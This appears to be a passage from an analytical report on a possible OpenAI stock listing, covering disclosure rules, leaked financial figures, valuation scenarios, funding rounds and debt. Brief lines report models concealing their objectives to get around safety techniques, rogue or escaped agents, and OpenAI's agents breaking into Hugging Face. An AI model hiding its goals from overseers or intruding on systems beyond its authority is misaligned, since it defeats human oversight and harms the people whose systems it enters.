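Reddit made such a disclosure before it listed. Its prospectus, published in February 2024, showed that Altman and his investment funds owned almost 9% of the company. Three months later, OpenAI signed a deal to use Reddit's content. The public learned the size of Altman's stake from Reddit's prospectus rather than from anything OpenAI had to publish.

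Listed companies must also report certain events on a form called the 8-K, usually within four business days. Asia Times describes greater disclosure as a "silver lining" of AI companies' growing dominance, and gives the example of Anthropic accidentally leaking the source code of its Claude Mythos model. A private company could keep quiet about such a leak, but a listed one would have to decide whether it mattered to investors and, if so, report it.

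Anthropic's prospectus is the best evidence of what OpenAI might have to admit. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks. Anthropic told investors that its models write much of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It also said the models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline". It warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

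Nolan considers Anthropic's risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public, whereas Mowshowitz finds them too mild. Both are probably right, since Nolan is comparing them with other companies' disclosures and Mowshowitz with what AI researchers fear. Investors find it harder to sue over a risk that the prospectus described, so companies have an incentive to list every danger they can think of. A long list is therefore weak evidence that a company takes the risks seriously.

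SpaceX disclosed in its IPO filing that the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of its chatbot Grok carry "heightened risks", including nonconsensual or exploitative imagery, according to WIRED's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. But the filing didn't mention that many of xAI's co-founders had left after SpaceX bought the company. On 16 June, four days after the shares began trading, SOC Investment Group, which represents shareholders, complained to the SEC about the omission, as Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reported.

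The other argument for listing, which Altman has made, is that ordinary people could share the gains. Large institutions have supplied most of the money for AI so far, and rounds above $100 million make up 94% of AI investment by value, according to AUT's *What happens when AI giants go public?*. After a listing, savers in index funds would own some of the shares without choosing to. US senator Elizabeth Warren considered this a danger in SpaceX's case, warning of "significant risks to ordinary investors and their retirement savings" (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Calls on SEC to Delay SpaceX IPO*, 2026).

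Most savers would gain or lose little at first, because large indexes generally count only freely traded shares. If $60 billion of OpenAI's shares joined an index worth $60 trillion, a saver with $50,000 in a fund tracking that index would own $50 of OpenAI. That amount would grow as insiders sold their shares to the public.

### What disclosure rules leave out

Most US disclosure rules depend on materiality. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy or sell. For an event that may never happen, courts weigh both how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company.

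This test leaves out much of the harm to other people. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, which is an expected loss of $5 billion. Shareholders of a $1 trillion company can lose no more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $1 billion, or 0.1% of the company's value. An investor might reasonably ignore a risk of that size, but the public would not.

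Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, makes a similar objection to Anthropic's prospectus. The prospectus covers job losses and rogue agents, but only as possible costs to Anthropic. It mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions workers losing their skills. Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering harm to everyone else. Such a statement might have to include the test result in the power station example, even if the company expected to lose no money over it.

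| Fact about a listed AI developer | Must the company publish it? |
|---|---|
| Revenue, losses and debts | Yes, in regular reports, with an audit once a year |
| Contracts with large shareholders or executives' own firms | Yes, above $120,000 |
| A hacker breaks into its systems | Yes, if material, within four business days of deciding that it is |
| Its own agents break into another company | No specific rule; only if material, or if it leads to an important lawsuit |
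| Testers find a dangerous ability | Usually not, unless silence would make another statement misleading |
| It weakens a safeguard or stops training a model | No specific rule |

The list of events is narrow. The rule on hacking, for example, covers only incidents that endanger the reporting company's own systems or data. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the rule would have applied more clearly to Hugging Face than to OpenAI if both companies had been listed.

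Companies also tend to report good news. Strauss and colleagues examined more than 7,800 8-K filings about AI and found that about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive. *Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?* uses the same data to argue that companies under-report model failures and changes to safeguards. Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to make companies report AI incidents within four days and include a section on AI risks in every annual report. The SEC's rule on disclosing hacks is an encouraging precedent, but it took 12 years to become binding after the first guidance in 2011.

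OpenAI doesn't have to list to disclose more. Moini, in *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, argues that a company's size should trigger disclosure duties whether or not it sells shares to the public. Strauss and colleagues would reverse the 2012 changes that made it easier for large companies to stay private. OpenAI could also publish audited accounts voluntarily. The case for listing as a route to accountability therefore assumes that Congress won't require this disclosure from private companies and OpenAI won't volunteer it, which seems realistic while the SEC is proposing to require less disclosure.

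### Where the two views part

Much of the disagreement depends on whether safety failures cost developers enough money. Shareholders will want careful testing if an escaped AI agent drives away customers or leads to large fines. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to look for safety incidents in Anthropic's prospectus, but also to check whether stronger safeguards could slow its product releases. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm* notes that Anthropic agreed to pay copyright holders $1.5 billion in a 2025 settlement. People exposed to a danger that has not yet caused harm, however, usually have no grounds to sue.

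The two sides also make different assumptions about who would control a listed OpenAI. If the Foundation can ignore the share price, investors can't easily hurry the company or discipline it. Natalia Renta of Americans for Financial Reform accepts that large companies should go public rather than operate in secret, but argues in *SpaceX Took Official Step To Go Public* that companies have stripped shareholders of so many rights that a listing no longer brings the accountability it once did. Open MIC's *Investor Brief* (2026) objects to share structures that let a few insiders run AI companies without oversight.

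Shareholders' right to sue matters for the same reason. In *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO* (2026), Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, who speak for pension funds with more than $1 trillion, objected that SpaceX let only very large shareholders bring certain suits. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, lets companies require shareholders to hold up to 3% of the shares before bringing such suits, which would be $30 billion in a $1 trillion company. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, which has no such general threshold, so its shareholders would have more power to sue over misconduct, and its executives would have more reason to fear being sued.

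It is also unclear whether public investors punish a delay more than private ones do, or whether developers publish less about dangerous models once buyers of their shares can sue. Researchers could study the second question by comparing Anthropic's safety reports from before and after its listing, but its shares have traded only since November.

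## Can OpenAI's revenue support a trillion dollars?

OpenAI's leaked financial figures suggest that $1 trillion is too much for the business as it stands. On fairly ordinary assumptions about profit, a buyer at that price needs OpenAI's revenue to reach about $350 billion in 2030, ten times what the company expects for 2026. OpenAI forecast that amount in July, so the price is fair only if the company meets its forecast and also becomes very profitable.

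| Figure | Amount | Origin | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $13.07 billion | Audited accounts | Leaked |
| Operating loss, 2025 | $20.92 billion | Audited accounts | Leaked |
| Cash burn, 2025 | $8 billion | Unnamed sources | Leaked |
| Annualized revenue, late 2025 | Over $20 billion | Friar | Stated by the company |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | Figures given to investors | Leaked |
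| Adjusted operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion | Investor documents | Leaked |
| Annualized revenue, end of November 2026 | About $50 billion | Unnamed sources | Leaked |
| Revenue, 2026 | $35 billion | OpenAI's forecast | Leaked |
| Cash burn, 2026 | $45 billion | OpenAI's forecast | Leaked |
| Revenue, 2030 | $350 billion | OpenAI's forecast of July 2026 | Leaked |
| Money still to raise through 2030 | $207 billion | HSBC, November 2025 | Estimated |

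The leaked 2025 accounts may be better evidence than Friar's official statement of $20 billion. Auditors had tested the accounts before they leaked, whereas the $20 billion is an informal measure that OpenAI can calculate as it likes.

### The 2025 accounts

In June, Zitron (2026) published the main figures from OpenAI's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times independently verified them. Research and development, which includes training new models, cost $19.18 billion, more than all of OpenAI's revenue. Providing its services directly cost $7.5 billion, marketing cost $5.73 billion and administration cost $1.57 billion.

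OpenAI spent $2.60 for each dollar of revenue, down from $3.37 in 2024. Edwards (2026), in *OpenAI's financials have leaked, showing $21 billion in losses*, gave these figures as $1.60 and $2.37, which are its operating losses per dollar of revenue.

The $38.5 billion loss that Zitron highlights is a poor measure of OpenAI's business. OpenAI booked a non-cash loss of $41.55 billion because convertible stakes and warrants held by its investors changed in value in the year it reorganized. It then assigned part of its total loss to other owners, which left $38.5 billion.

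Babu and Rooprai reported for Reuters in February that OpenAI "spent $8 billion" in 2025, citing an unnamed source. The figure is almost certainly cash burn, because total spending was $34 billion and 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, a Chinese summary of a report in The Information, gives $8 billion as the cash burn for that year. Cash burn can be much smaller than an operating loss because paying staff in shares uses no cash and some bills fall due later. For example, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of the year. The published figures don't show what made up the rest of the difference between OpenAI's cash burn and its operating loss.

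OpenAI's accounts show that it kept 43% of its revenue after direct costs in 2025, up from 28% in 2024. But The Information reported an "adjusted" version of this gross margin that fell from 40% to 33%, according to Babu and Rooprai. The two versions must count different costs. The adjusted figure may include the cost of running ChatGPT for people who don't pay, which a company could instead treat as marketing. Investors will want to know which version is more accurate, because the valuation depends partly on whether OpenAI's margin improves or worsens as it grows.

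### Faster sales, then a pause

OpenAI's revenue rose almost 50% in the third quarter of 2026, from $6.7 billion to $10 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The adjusted operating loss grew more slowly, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. OpenAI therefore lost $1.09 for each dollar of sales, down from about $1.50 in the second quarter.

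The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of staff pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting. Including it gives the $13.5 billion loss that the Financial Times reported. This pay is a cost to anyone who buys at the listing, because it dilutes their stake. With it included, revenue covered about 43% of OpenAI's costs in the third quarter, up from roughly 35% in the second.

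Brockman said in early November that sales to businesses had doubled during the quarter and now made up more than half of revenue. These are among the few recent figures to come from a named executive.

Growth then seems to have stopped. Annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below OpenAI's internal target, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). That implies a target of around $62 billion. The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing", which is true over the year even if October and November were flat.

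Two flat months are weak evidence about the next four years, and annualized revenue is an imprecise measure. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), citing the Journal, describes it as revenue from active subscriptions plus a year's usage projected from recent data. A few busy weeks could raise the usage part considerably. Annualized revenue is also well above a growing company's actual sales. Ghaffary reported that Friar said OpenAI's annualized revenue topped $20 billion in 2025. Audited revenue for the year was about a third lower.

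### Why $70 billion became $50 billion

On 29 September, Axios reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was almost $70 billion (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). Nine days later it reported $50 billion, although OpenAI had lost no sales in between. Mills (2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the higher figure came from information the company had shared with investors who wanted to compare OpenAI with Anthropic. That figure counted sales through partners the way Anthropic does.

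The accounting professor Francine McKenna gave Mills the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. US accounting rules allow both methods, depending on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the service.

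Suppose the provider keeps $30 of that $100 and the developer spends $50 on running the model. The developer makes a $20 profit either way. Anthropic's method shows a 20% margin on $100 of revenue, and OpenAI's shows a 29% margin on $70. OpenAI's method therefore makes a company look smaller but more profitable, and makes a given valuation look higher relative to revenue.

The $20 billion difference is too large to be an ordinary sales commission. If partners kept 20% of what they sold, they would have had to sell $100 billion, more than the $70 billion total. Partners must have kept at least 29%, and probably far more, since OpenAI also sells directly to millions of subscribers. Most likely, a partner such as Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own data centres and sells them as its own service, so it keeps most of what customers pay.

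The $50 billion figure also fits better with OpenAI's quarterly sales. Mills wrote in September that annualized revenue had grown by more than 70% since the start of the third quarter. If it grew 70% to reach $50 billion, it started the quarter at about $29 billion. Steady growth from there would produce roughly $10 billion of sales in three months, which is what OpenAI told investors. Reaching $70 billion at the same pace would have produced about $14 billion.

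### Forecasts and the money still missing

OpenAI has tended to beat its yearly revenue forecasts. It expected $10 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion. In February 2026 it forecast more than $280 billion for 2030, split almost equally between consumers and businesses. By July it had raised this to $350 billion, according to *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (鲍, 2026). The company may still fall short of this forecast, as it did with its target for November.

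Its spending forecasts for 2026 were much further off. In February OpenAI expected to burn $25 billion in cash, and by December it expected to burn $45 billion. It had meanwhile raised its revenue forecast for the year by about $5 billion (16%), to $35 billion, as 杨 reported. Part of the extra spending may be preparation for 2027, when OpenAI expects to bring in $105 billion in revenue and burn another $40 billion in cash, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*.

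The 2027 forecast of $105 billion in sales is the first real test of the longer plan. If annualized revenue is still $50 billion at the end of December, sales would have to grow by about 11% every month of 2027 to reach that total, and annualized revenue would end the year at about $175 billion. OpenAI grew faster last summer, when revenue rose 70% in three months, or about 19% a month, but it has barely grown since.

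OpenAI's July presentation forecast a total cash burn of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, down from the $305 billion forecast in May. According to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), the presentation also put spending on compute and infrastructure at $856 billion, up from a February target of about $600 billion. OpenAI expects total revenue of about $840 billion over the same five years, so this spending alone would use up all of it.

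OpenAI already has part of the $278 billion. It began 2026 with roughly $25 billion in cash, raised $122 billion in March and took in $11 billion in November, which leaves about $120 billion to find by 2030. It will need more if Amazon withholds the conditional part of its March investment or if OpenAI wants to keep a reserve. Subtracting the March and November money from HSBC's older estimate of $207 billion leaves $74 billion. HSBC made its own assumptions about revenue and costs a year ago, so the two results needn't match. The $60 billion that OpenAI considered raising in its listing would not be enough on either estimate.

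OpenAI is unlikely to run out of money before it lists. It held more than $100 billion at the end of September, according to 杨, and a source told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. The larger figure may include investments or money received later. Even $100 billion would last more than two years at the rate OpenAI expects to spend in 2027.

### From revenue to a valuation

Investors can't value OpenAI on its profits, because it has none. They can instead estimate what it will earn once it has grown, work out what the company would be worth then, and reduce that sum to reflect the wait and the risk:

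Value today = revenue in 2030 × profit margin × price-to-profit ratio ÷ (1 + required return)⁴

To meet the lower forecast of $280 billion in 2030, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow 68% a year from $35 billion in 2026. Starting from the $50 billion annual rate reached late in 2026 gives about 54% a year, but this understates the growth needed because it compares a late-year rate with a full year's sales. Very few companies of this size have grown so fast, but Nvidia did. Its yearly revenue rose from about $27 billion to more than $200 billion in the four years to January 2026, largely because AI developers and their cloud suppliers bought its chips.

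If OpenAI kept 25% of its $280 billion in 2030 revenue as profit, it would earn $70 billion. At 20 times profit, which is fairly typical for a large US company, it would be worth $1.4 trillion in 2030. An investor who wants a 15% yearly return for taking such a risk would value it at about $800 billion today, which is $1.4 trillion divided by 1.15 once for each of the four years.

| Revenue in 2030 | Profit margin | Price ÷ profit | Required return | Value in 2030 | Value today |
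|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $280 billion | 25% | 20 | 15% | $1.4 trillion | $800 billion |
| $140 billion | 25% | 20 | 15% | $700 billion | $400 billion |
| $280 billion | 10% | 20 | 15% | $560 billion | $320 billion |
| $350 billion | 25% | 20 | 15% | $1.75 trillion | $1 trillion |
| $280 billion | 31% | 20 | 15% | $1.74 trillion | $1 trillion |
| $280 billion | 25% | 25 | 15% | $1.75 trillion | $1 trillion |
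| $280 billion | 25% | 20 | 8.8% | $1.4 trillion | $1 trillion |

The last four rows show different ways to reach $1 trillion. An investor can expect more revenue, a higher margin or a higher price for each dollar of profit, or accept a lower return. Accepting a lower return is hard to defend, because 8.8% a year is less than the long-run average return on US shares, and OpenAI is far riskier than the average company. Justifying the current private round's $1.25 trillion valuation would take about $437 billion of revenue in 2030 if the other assumptions stay the same.

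The outcome could also differ widely from any single forecast. Suppose an investor sees an even chance that OpenAI reaches only $140 billion of revenue in 2030, which would make it worth $400 billion today. For $1 trillion to be a fair average, the better outcome would have to be worth $1.6 trillion today, which would require $560 billion of revenue in 2030. Optimists can reply that AI able to do most office work might earn that much or more, though pessimists can point out that OpenAI could end up worth far less than $400 billion. Investors who weigh outcomes this way might also accept a return below 15%, since part of the 15% already pays them for the risk of failure.

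### Could OpenAI keep a quarter of its revenue?

The 25% margin is at least as uncertain as the revenue. Margins differ widely among established technology companies. Microsoft's was about 36% in its 2025 financial year, while Amazon's was about 9% in 2024. OpenAI sells software, as Microsoft does, but its computing costs rise with use.

In the third quarter, OpenAI had annualized revenue of $40 billion and annualized costs of $94 billion, including shares given to staff. To make a 25% profit on revenue of $280 billion, it would have to keep costs to $210 billion, even if it owed no tax because of past losses. Revenue would have to grow sevenfold while costs only slightly more than doubled.

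This could happen because some costs don't have to rise with sales. A model costs the same to train whether ten million people use it or a billion. If direct costs stayed at 57% of revenue, as in the audited 2025 accounts, they would come to about $161 billion in 2030. OpenAI could then spend $49 billion on research, marketing and administration, up from about $26 billion in 2025, and still make its 25% margin. Those budgets would nearly double in five years, but they could not keep growing as fast as they have.

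The July plan looks harder to reconcile with a 25% margin. Its $856 billion for compute and infrastructure averages $171 billion a year, and the annual figure will probably be higher by 2030. Even with the $350 billion of revenue in the same plan, a 25% margin would leave at most about $262 billion for all of OpenAI's costs. But a company that buys chips pays for them at once and spreads the cost over several years in its accounts, so OpenAI could report a profit in 2030 while still spending more cash than it takes in.

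Price cuts have helped bring customers back. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) lists "aggressive price cuts" among the reasons for OpenAI's recovery, alongside new models and agents. Lower prices make the revenue target easier to reach but the profit target harder. A company with $350 billion in revenue and a 20% margin makes $70 billion in profit, the same as one with $280 billion in revenue and a 25% margin, so the extra revenue does not make it worth more.

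### How new shares shrink an early buyer's part

The valuations above are for the whole company, and someone who buys at the listing will own a smaller part of it by 2030. OpenAI paid staff $2.6 billion in shares in the third quarter. At that rate, and at a $1 trillion valuation, staff pay would increase the number of shares by about 1% a year. If OpenAI has to raise $120 billion and the listing brings in half, selling shares to raise the rest would add another 5% or 6%. In total, the number of shares might grow by about 10% in four years.

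If the invented company goes from 10 billion shares at $100 each to 11 billion shares by 2030, and is then worth $1.4 trillion, each share will be worth $127 instead of $140. Someone who bought at $100 would earn about 6% a year, compared with almost 9% if the company had issued no new shares. For the buyer to earn 15% a year, the company would have to be worth $1.92 trillion, which would require $385 billion of revenue at the same profit margin and price-to-profit ratio.

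Selling new shares at a fair price doesn't by itself make existing shareholders poorer, because OpenAI receives cash in return. But the $1.4 trillion figure already assumes that OpenAI has raised this cash and spent it on reaching $280 billion of revenue. Counting that revenue while ignoring the shares sold to fund it would overstate the value of the early buyer's stake.

OpenAI could borrow instead, which would leave the number of shares unchanged but add interest. If it borrowed the whole $120 billion at the 9% that Anthropic agreed to pay on its Broadcom notes, it would pay almost $11 billion a year in interest. That would reduce a $70 billion profit by about 15%.

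### OpenAI's price beside Anthropic's

Buyers will also compare OpenAI with Anthropic, which listed at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate, so investors paid roughly 22 times its annual revenue. OpenAI's quarterly revenue of $10 billion comes to $40 billion a year.

The comparison depends heavily on how each company counts partner sales. If Anthropic's method raised OpenAI's revenue by the same proportion for the whole quarter as for September, the quarter's $10 billion would become about $14 billion, or $56 billion at an annual rate.

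| | OpenAI, own method | OpenAI, Anthropic's method | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue over a full year | $40 billion | About $56 billion | $68 billion |
| Price ÷ revenue at $1 trillion | 25 | 18 | – |
| Price ÷ revenue at $1.25 trillion | 31 | 22 | – |
| Price ÷ revenue at Anthropic's $1.5 trillion listing | – | – | 22 |
| Value of OpenAI at 22 times revenue | About $885 billion | About $1.24 trillion | – |

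OpenAI's private round values it at almost the same multiple of revenue as Anthropic's listing if OpenAI's revenue is counted using Anthropic's method. Applying that multiple to revenue counted using OpenAI's own method gives a valuation below $1 trillion. OpenAI's bankers therefore have good reason to show investors the larger revenue figure from Anthropic's method, as long as they explain what it includes.

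OpenAI had smaller sales than Anthropic, but its loss was almost 24 times Anthropic's $567 million. Counting revenue differently does not reduce that loss. On the adjusted measure Anthropic made a 15% profit, and it took in $2.6 billion more cash than it spent, according to 杨. OpenAI's private valuation is about 17% below Anthropic's valuation at its listing. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times, according to Dina, "They do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another."

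A company with large losses can deserve the same multiple if it is growing much faster. But in the third quarter OpenAI grew only slightly faster than Anthropic, by almost 50% against 47%. If OpenAI's revenue has been flat since September, a buyer who pays Anthropic's multiple for it is counting on both its growth and its margins to recover.

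## Could private investors and lenders pay instead?

OpenAI can probably cover its losses with private money until the middle of 2028. But the money it has raised so far won't last until 2030. A listing could also force Amazon to pay part of what it has promised.

### From $500 billion to $1.25 trillion

In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of their shares to investors at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. The sale raised OpenAI's valuation but brought it no cash, because the money went to the sellers.

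The next round brought in far more. In February 2026, Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank agreed to invest $110 billion at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. Other investors had added $12 billion by the end of March, which took the round to $122 billion and the post-money valuation to $852 billion. The first three companies supplied 90% of the money. The later investors apparently paid the same price per share, since the pre-money valuation hadn't changed.

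In the autumn OpenAI turned mainly to financial investors, who were harder to persuade. In mid-September they offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). At the end of that month OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI hopes to raise $30B in new funding round*) at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. After some investors objected to the price, OpenAI lowered it on 22 October to a final $1.25 trillion, close to their first offer, and asked for signatures by the end of the following week (Dina, 2026).

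When that deadline arrived, OpenAI also cut its fundraising target to about $20 billion. Some investors had reduced their commitments as AI shares fell, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026).

The lower valuation hurt OpenAI much less than the shortfall in funding. If both valuations are pre-money, new investors putting in $30 billion would have received 2.1% of the company at $1.4 trillion and 2.3% at $1.25 trillion, a difference worth about $3 billion. But OpenAI had received only $11 billion by early November, $19 billion less than it first wanted.

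### The state of the autumn round

OpenAI had received the $11 billion by 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首期融资110亿美元到账 估值升至1.25万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. The summary names Coatue and the asset manager T. Rowe Price among the first to pay. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) adds SoftBank and MGX. Like Amazon's investment, the Emirati investors' money came with a business deal, under which OpenAI was to get an option to lease new computing capacity in the region.

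Two days later Friar said the round was still open, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026). On 12 November, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) relayed a social media post about a CNBC report that the total had reached $15 billion. The Financial Times still put the total at about $11 billion on 1 December. The $11 billion figure has better support, but Faisal describes it as a "first close", meaning the first batch of investors to sign and pay, so the two figures could both be right if another $4 billion arrived afterwards.

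OpenAI has since given investors more time. It had wanted to finish before Anthropic listed, because the two companies draw on similar investors, but it missed that date. It also plans to let wealthy individuals buy shares at the same $1.25 trillion valuation. That may not help much. One adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients was interested, and that existing investors had needed "lots of arm twisting". Landymore reported complaints from other investors that OpenAI's finances were opaque. A public prospectus would address that complaint better than another private presentation.

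The $1.25 trillion valuation almost certainly excludes the new money, as CNBC reported, though most reports don't specify. Friar said the new valuation was almost one and a half times that of the March round, which is consistent with either case. The ratio to the March valuation of $852 billion is 1.47 if the $1.25 trillion already includes the new money, and 1.49 if the $20 billion has to be added.

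| Round | New money for OpenAI | Pre-money valuation | Post-money valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, staff share sale | None | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| February 2026, as announced | $110 billion | $730 billion | $840 billion |
| March 2026, as completed | $122 billion | $730 billion | $852 billion |
| Autumn 2026, first close | $11 billion | $1.25 trillion | $1.26 trillion |
| Autumn 2026, if OpenAI reaches its target | $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | $1.27 trillion |

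### What Amazon has to pay, and when

Amazon had to pay the first $15 billion of its investment in OpenAI by 31 March 2026. The technology news site GeekWire found in Amazon's SEC filings that the company can buy the other $35 billion of shares whenever it likes, but may have to buy them if OpenAI lists or a certain milestone is reached.

Nobody outside the deal knows what the milestone is, because the companies blacked out its definition in the public copy. If OpenAI reaches it, Amazon has five business days to pay.

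Many reports identify the milestone as artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. That claim goes back to a report in The Information, which Sharma summarized for Reuters in *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*. The report appeared two days before the deal, while the companies were still negotiating. They may have kept an AGI condition in the final version, replaced it with a condition such as a revenue target, or dropped it.

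Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was "not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". This is weak evidence about whether AGI is the hidden milestone that would require Amazon to pay, because he was talking about agreements that end at AGI. GeekWire, however, thinks he ruled AGI out as the milestone.

Under the public terms, once OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing, it can oblige Amazon to buy all the remaining shares by sending a notice. Amazon must pay within four weeks of the notice or within five business days of the public prospectus, whichever is later. If OpenAI gave notice on 1 March 2027 and published its prospectus on 3 May, Amazon would have until 10 May to pay.

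The confidential filing in June 2026 therefore did not make Amazon's $35 billion due. Even if OpenAI sent the notice that month, the deadline can't come until the company publishes a prospectus, which it hasn't done. Amazon could still have paid early by choice, or because OpenAI reached the milestone.

According to GeekWire, Amazon's $35 billion payment depends on OpenAI's prospectus rather than on a completed sale. OpenAI has to publish the prospectus at least 15 days before the roadshow, so the money would probably arrive before any member of the public bought a share. OpenAI might collect it even if it then called off the offering, but the companies blacked out other conditions for the purchase, and one of them could prevent this.

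Amazon's obligation ends on 31 December 2028, or earlier if the two companies terminate their agreement to develop products together. The conditions for terminating that agreement aren't public. Until the obligation ends, either company can ask a court to make the other keep to the deal.

Amazon may want to buy the shares anyway. The filing gives the sum as $34,999,999,447.98, which suggests that the agreement fixes both the number of shares and their price. If Amazon pays the same price as other investors in the March round, its $35 billion would buy shares worth about $51 billion at the latest private valuation, or about $41 billion at a $1 trillion listing. But Amazon loses little by waiting, because it can keep its cash and still buy at the old price later. If OpenAI listed below $852 billion, Amazon would have to pay more than the shares were worth.

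### Money pledged and money received

The $852 billion valuation includes all of Amazon's $50 billion, although $35 billion of that is conditional. Without the conditional money, the post-money valuation would have been $817 billion. SoftBank and Nvidia also planned to pay in stages, with each investing its $30 billion in three instalments during the year, Sharma reported.

| Investor | Promised or sought | Probably received by early December 2026 |
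|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | $15 billion, or $50 billion if it paid early |
| SoftBank, March round | $30 billion | $30 billion, if it kept to its schedule |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | $30 billion, if it kept to its schedule |
| Other investors, March round | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Autumn round | Up to $20 billion | $11 billion, or $15 billion on CNBC's figure |
| Total | Up to $142 billion | $98 billion to $137 billion |

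OpenAI's reported cash balance suggests that the true total is above $98 billion. The company started 2026 with about $25 billion. Without Amazon's conditional money, the March round would have brought this to at most $112 billion by the end of September, before any losses. OpenAI reportedly still held more than $100 billion then, so without Amazon's money it would have had to burn less than $12 billion in nine months and then about $33 billion in the last three to reach the $45 billion it expects for the year. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) describes a sharp acceleration, but over the whole second half of the year.

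OpenAI probably had another source of money. Amazon may have paid some or all of the $35 billion early, OpenAI may have borrowed, or the reported balance may include investments that are not strictly cash. Even if Amazon had paid in full, OpenAI would have had about $120 billion at the end of November by these figures, less than the $130 billion one source reported. Audited accounts for 2026 would clear this up, and OpenAI will have to publish them if it lists after mid-February.

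### What lenders want from a company that loses money

OpenAI has borrowed little in its own name, as far as is publicly known. In October 2024 it arranged a credit line with nine banks, including JPMorgan Chase, that let it borrow up to $4 billion as needed. That amount would last about five weeks at the rate OpenAI expects to burn cash in 2027.

OpenAI's partners have borrowed far more. In November 2025 the Financial Times estimated that companies building or financing OpenAI's computing capacity, including Oracle, SoftBank, CoreWeave and the data centre builder Crusoe, had taken on or were arranging almost $100 billion of debt. OpenAI doesn't owe this money, but its payments to these companies help them repay the debt.

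In a typical deal, a builder might borrow $8 billion towards a $10 billion data centre and lease the building to Oracle, which would fill it with chips and sell the computing power to OpenAI. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe the rent. The lender would therefore be relying mostly on Oracle, an established and profitable company, and could charge less interest than if OpenAI were the tenant.

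This arrangement saves OpenAI from paying for the building itself, but Oracle has to charge OpenAI enough to cover its rent and chips and make a profit. Oracle also can't expand the arrangement without limit, because its lenders will ask how much of its income depends on one customer that loses money.

A lender to OpenAI itself would normally start by comparing the company's yearly profit with the interest on the loan. OpenAI has no profit, so the lender would have to look to other sources of repayment, such as OpenAI's cash, property the lender could seize, or money from future shareholders. Dina reported that OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. Many insurers and pension funds buy mainly rated bonds, so an unrated company has fewer potential lenders.

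Chips are awkward security for a loan because they lose value quickly. If OpenAI borrowed $10 billion to buy chips that would resell for only $4 billion two years later, a careful lender would want at least $6 billion back by then. OpenAI would be repaying $3 billion a year, plus interest, while already burning $40 billion a year.

Lenders can also require a company to keep a minimum amount of cash. Suppose OpenAI borrowed $30 billion and had to keep $20 billion in the bank. It could spend only $10 billion of the loan, enough for about three months, but would pay interest on all $30 billion. At 9%, the rate on Anthropic's Broadcom notes, the interest would be $2.7 billion a year.

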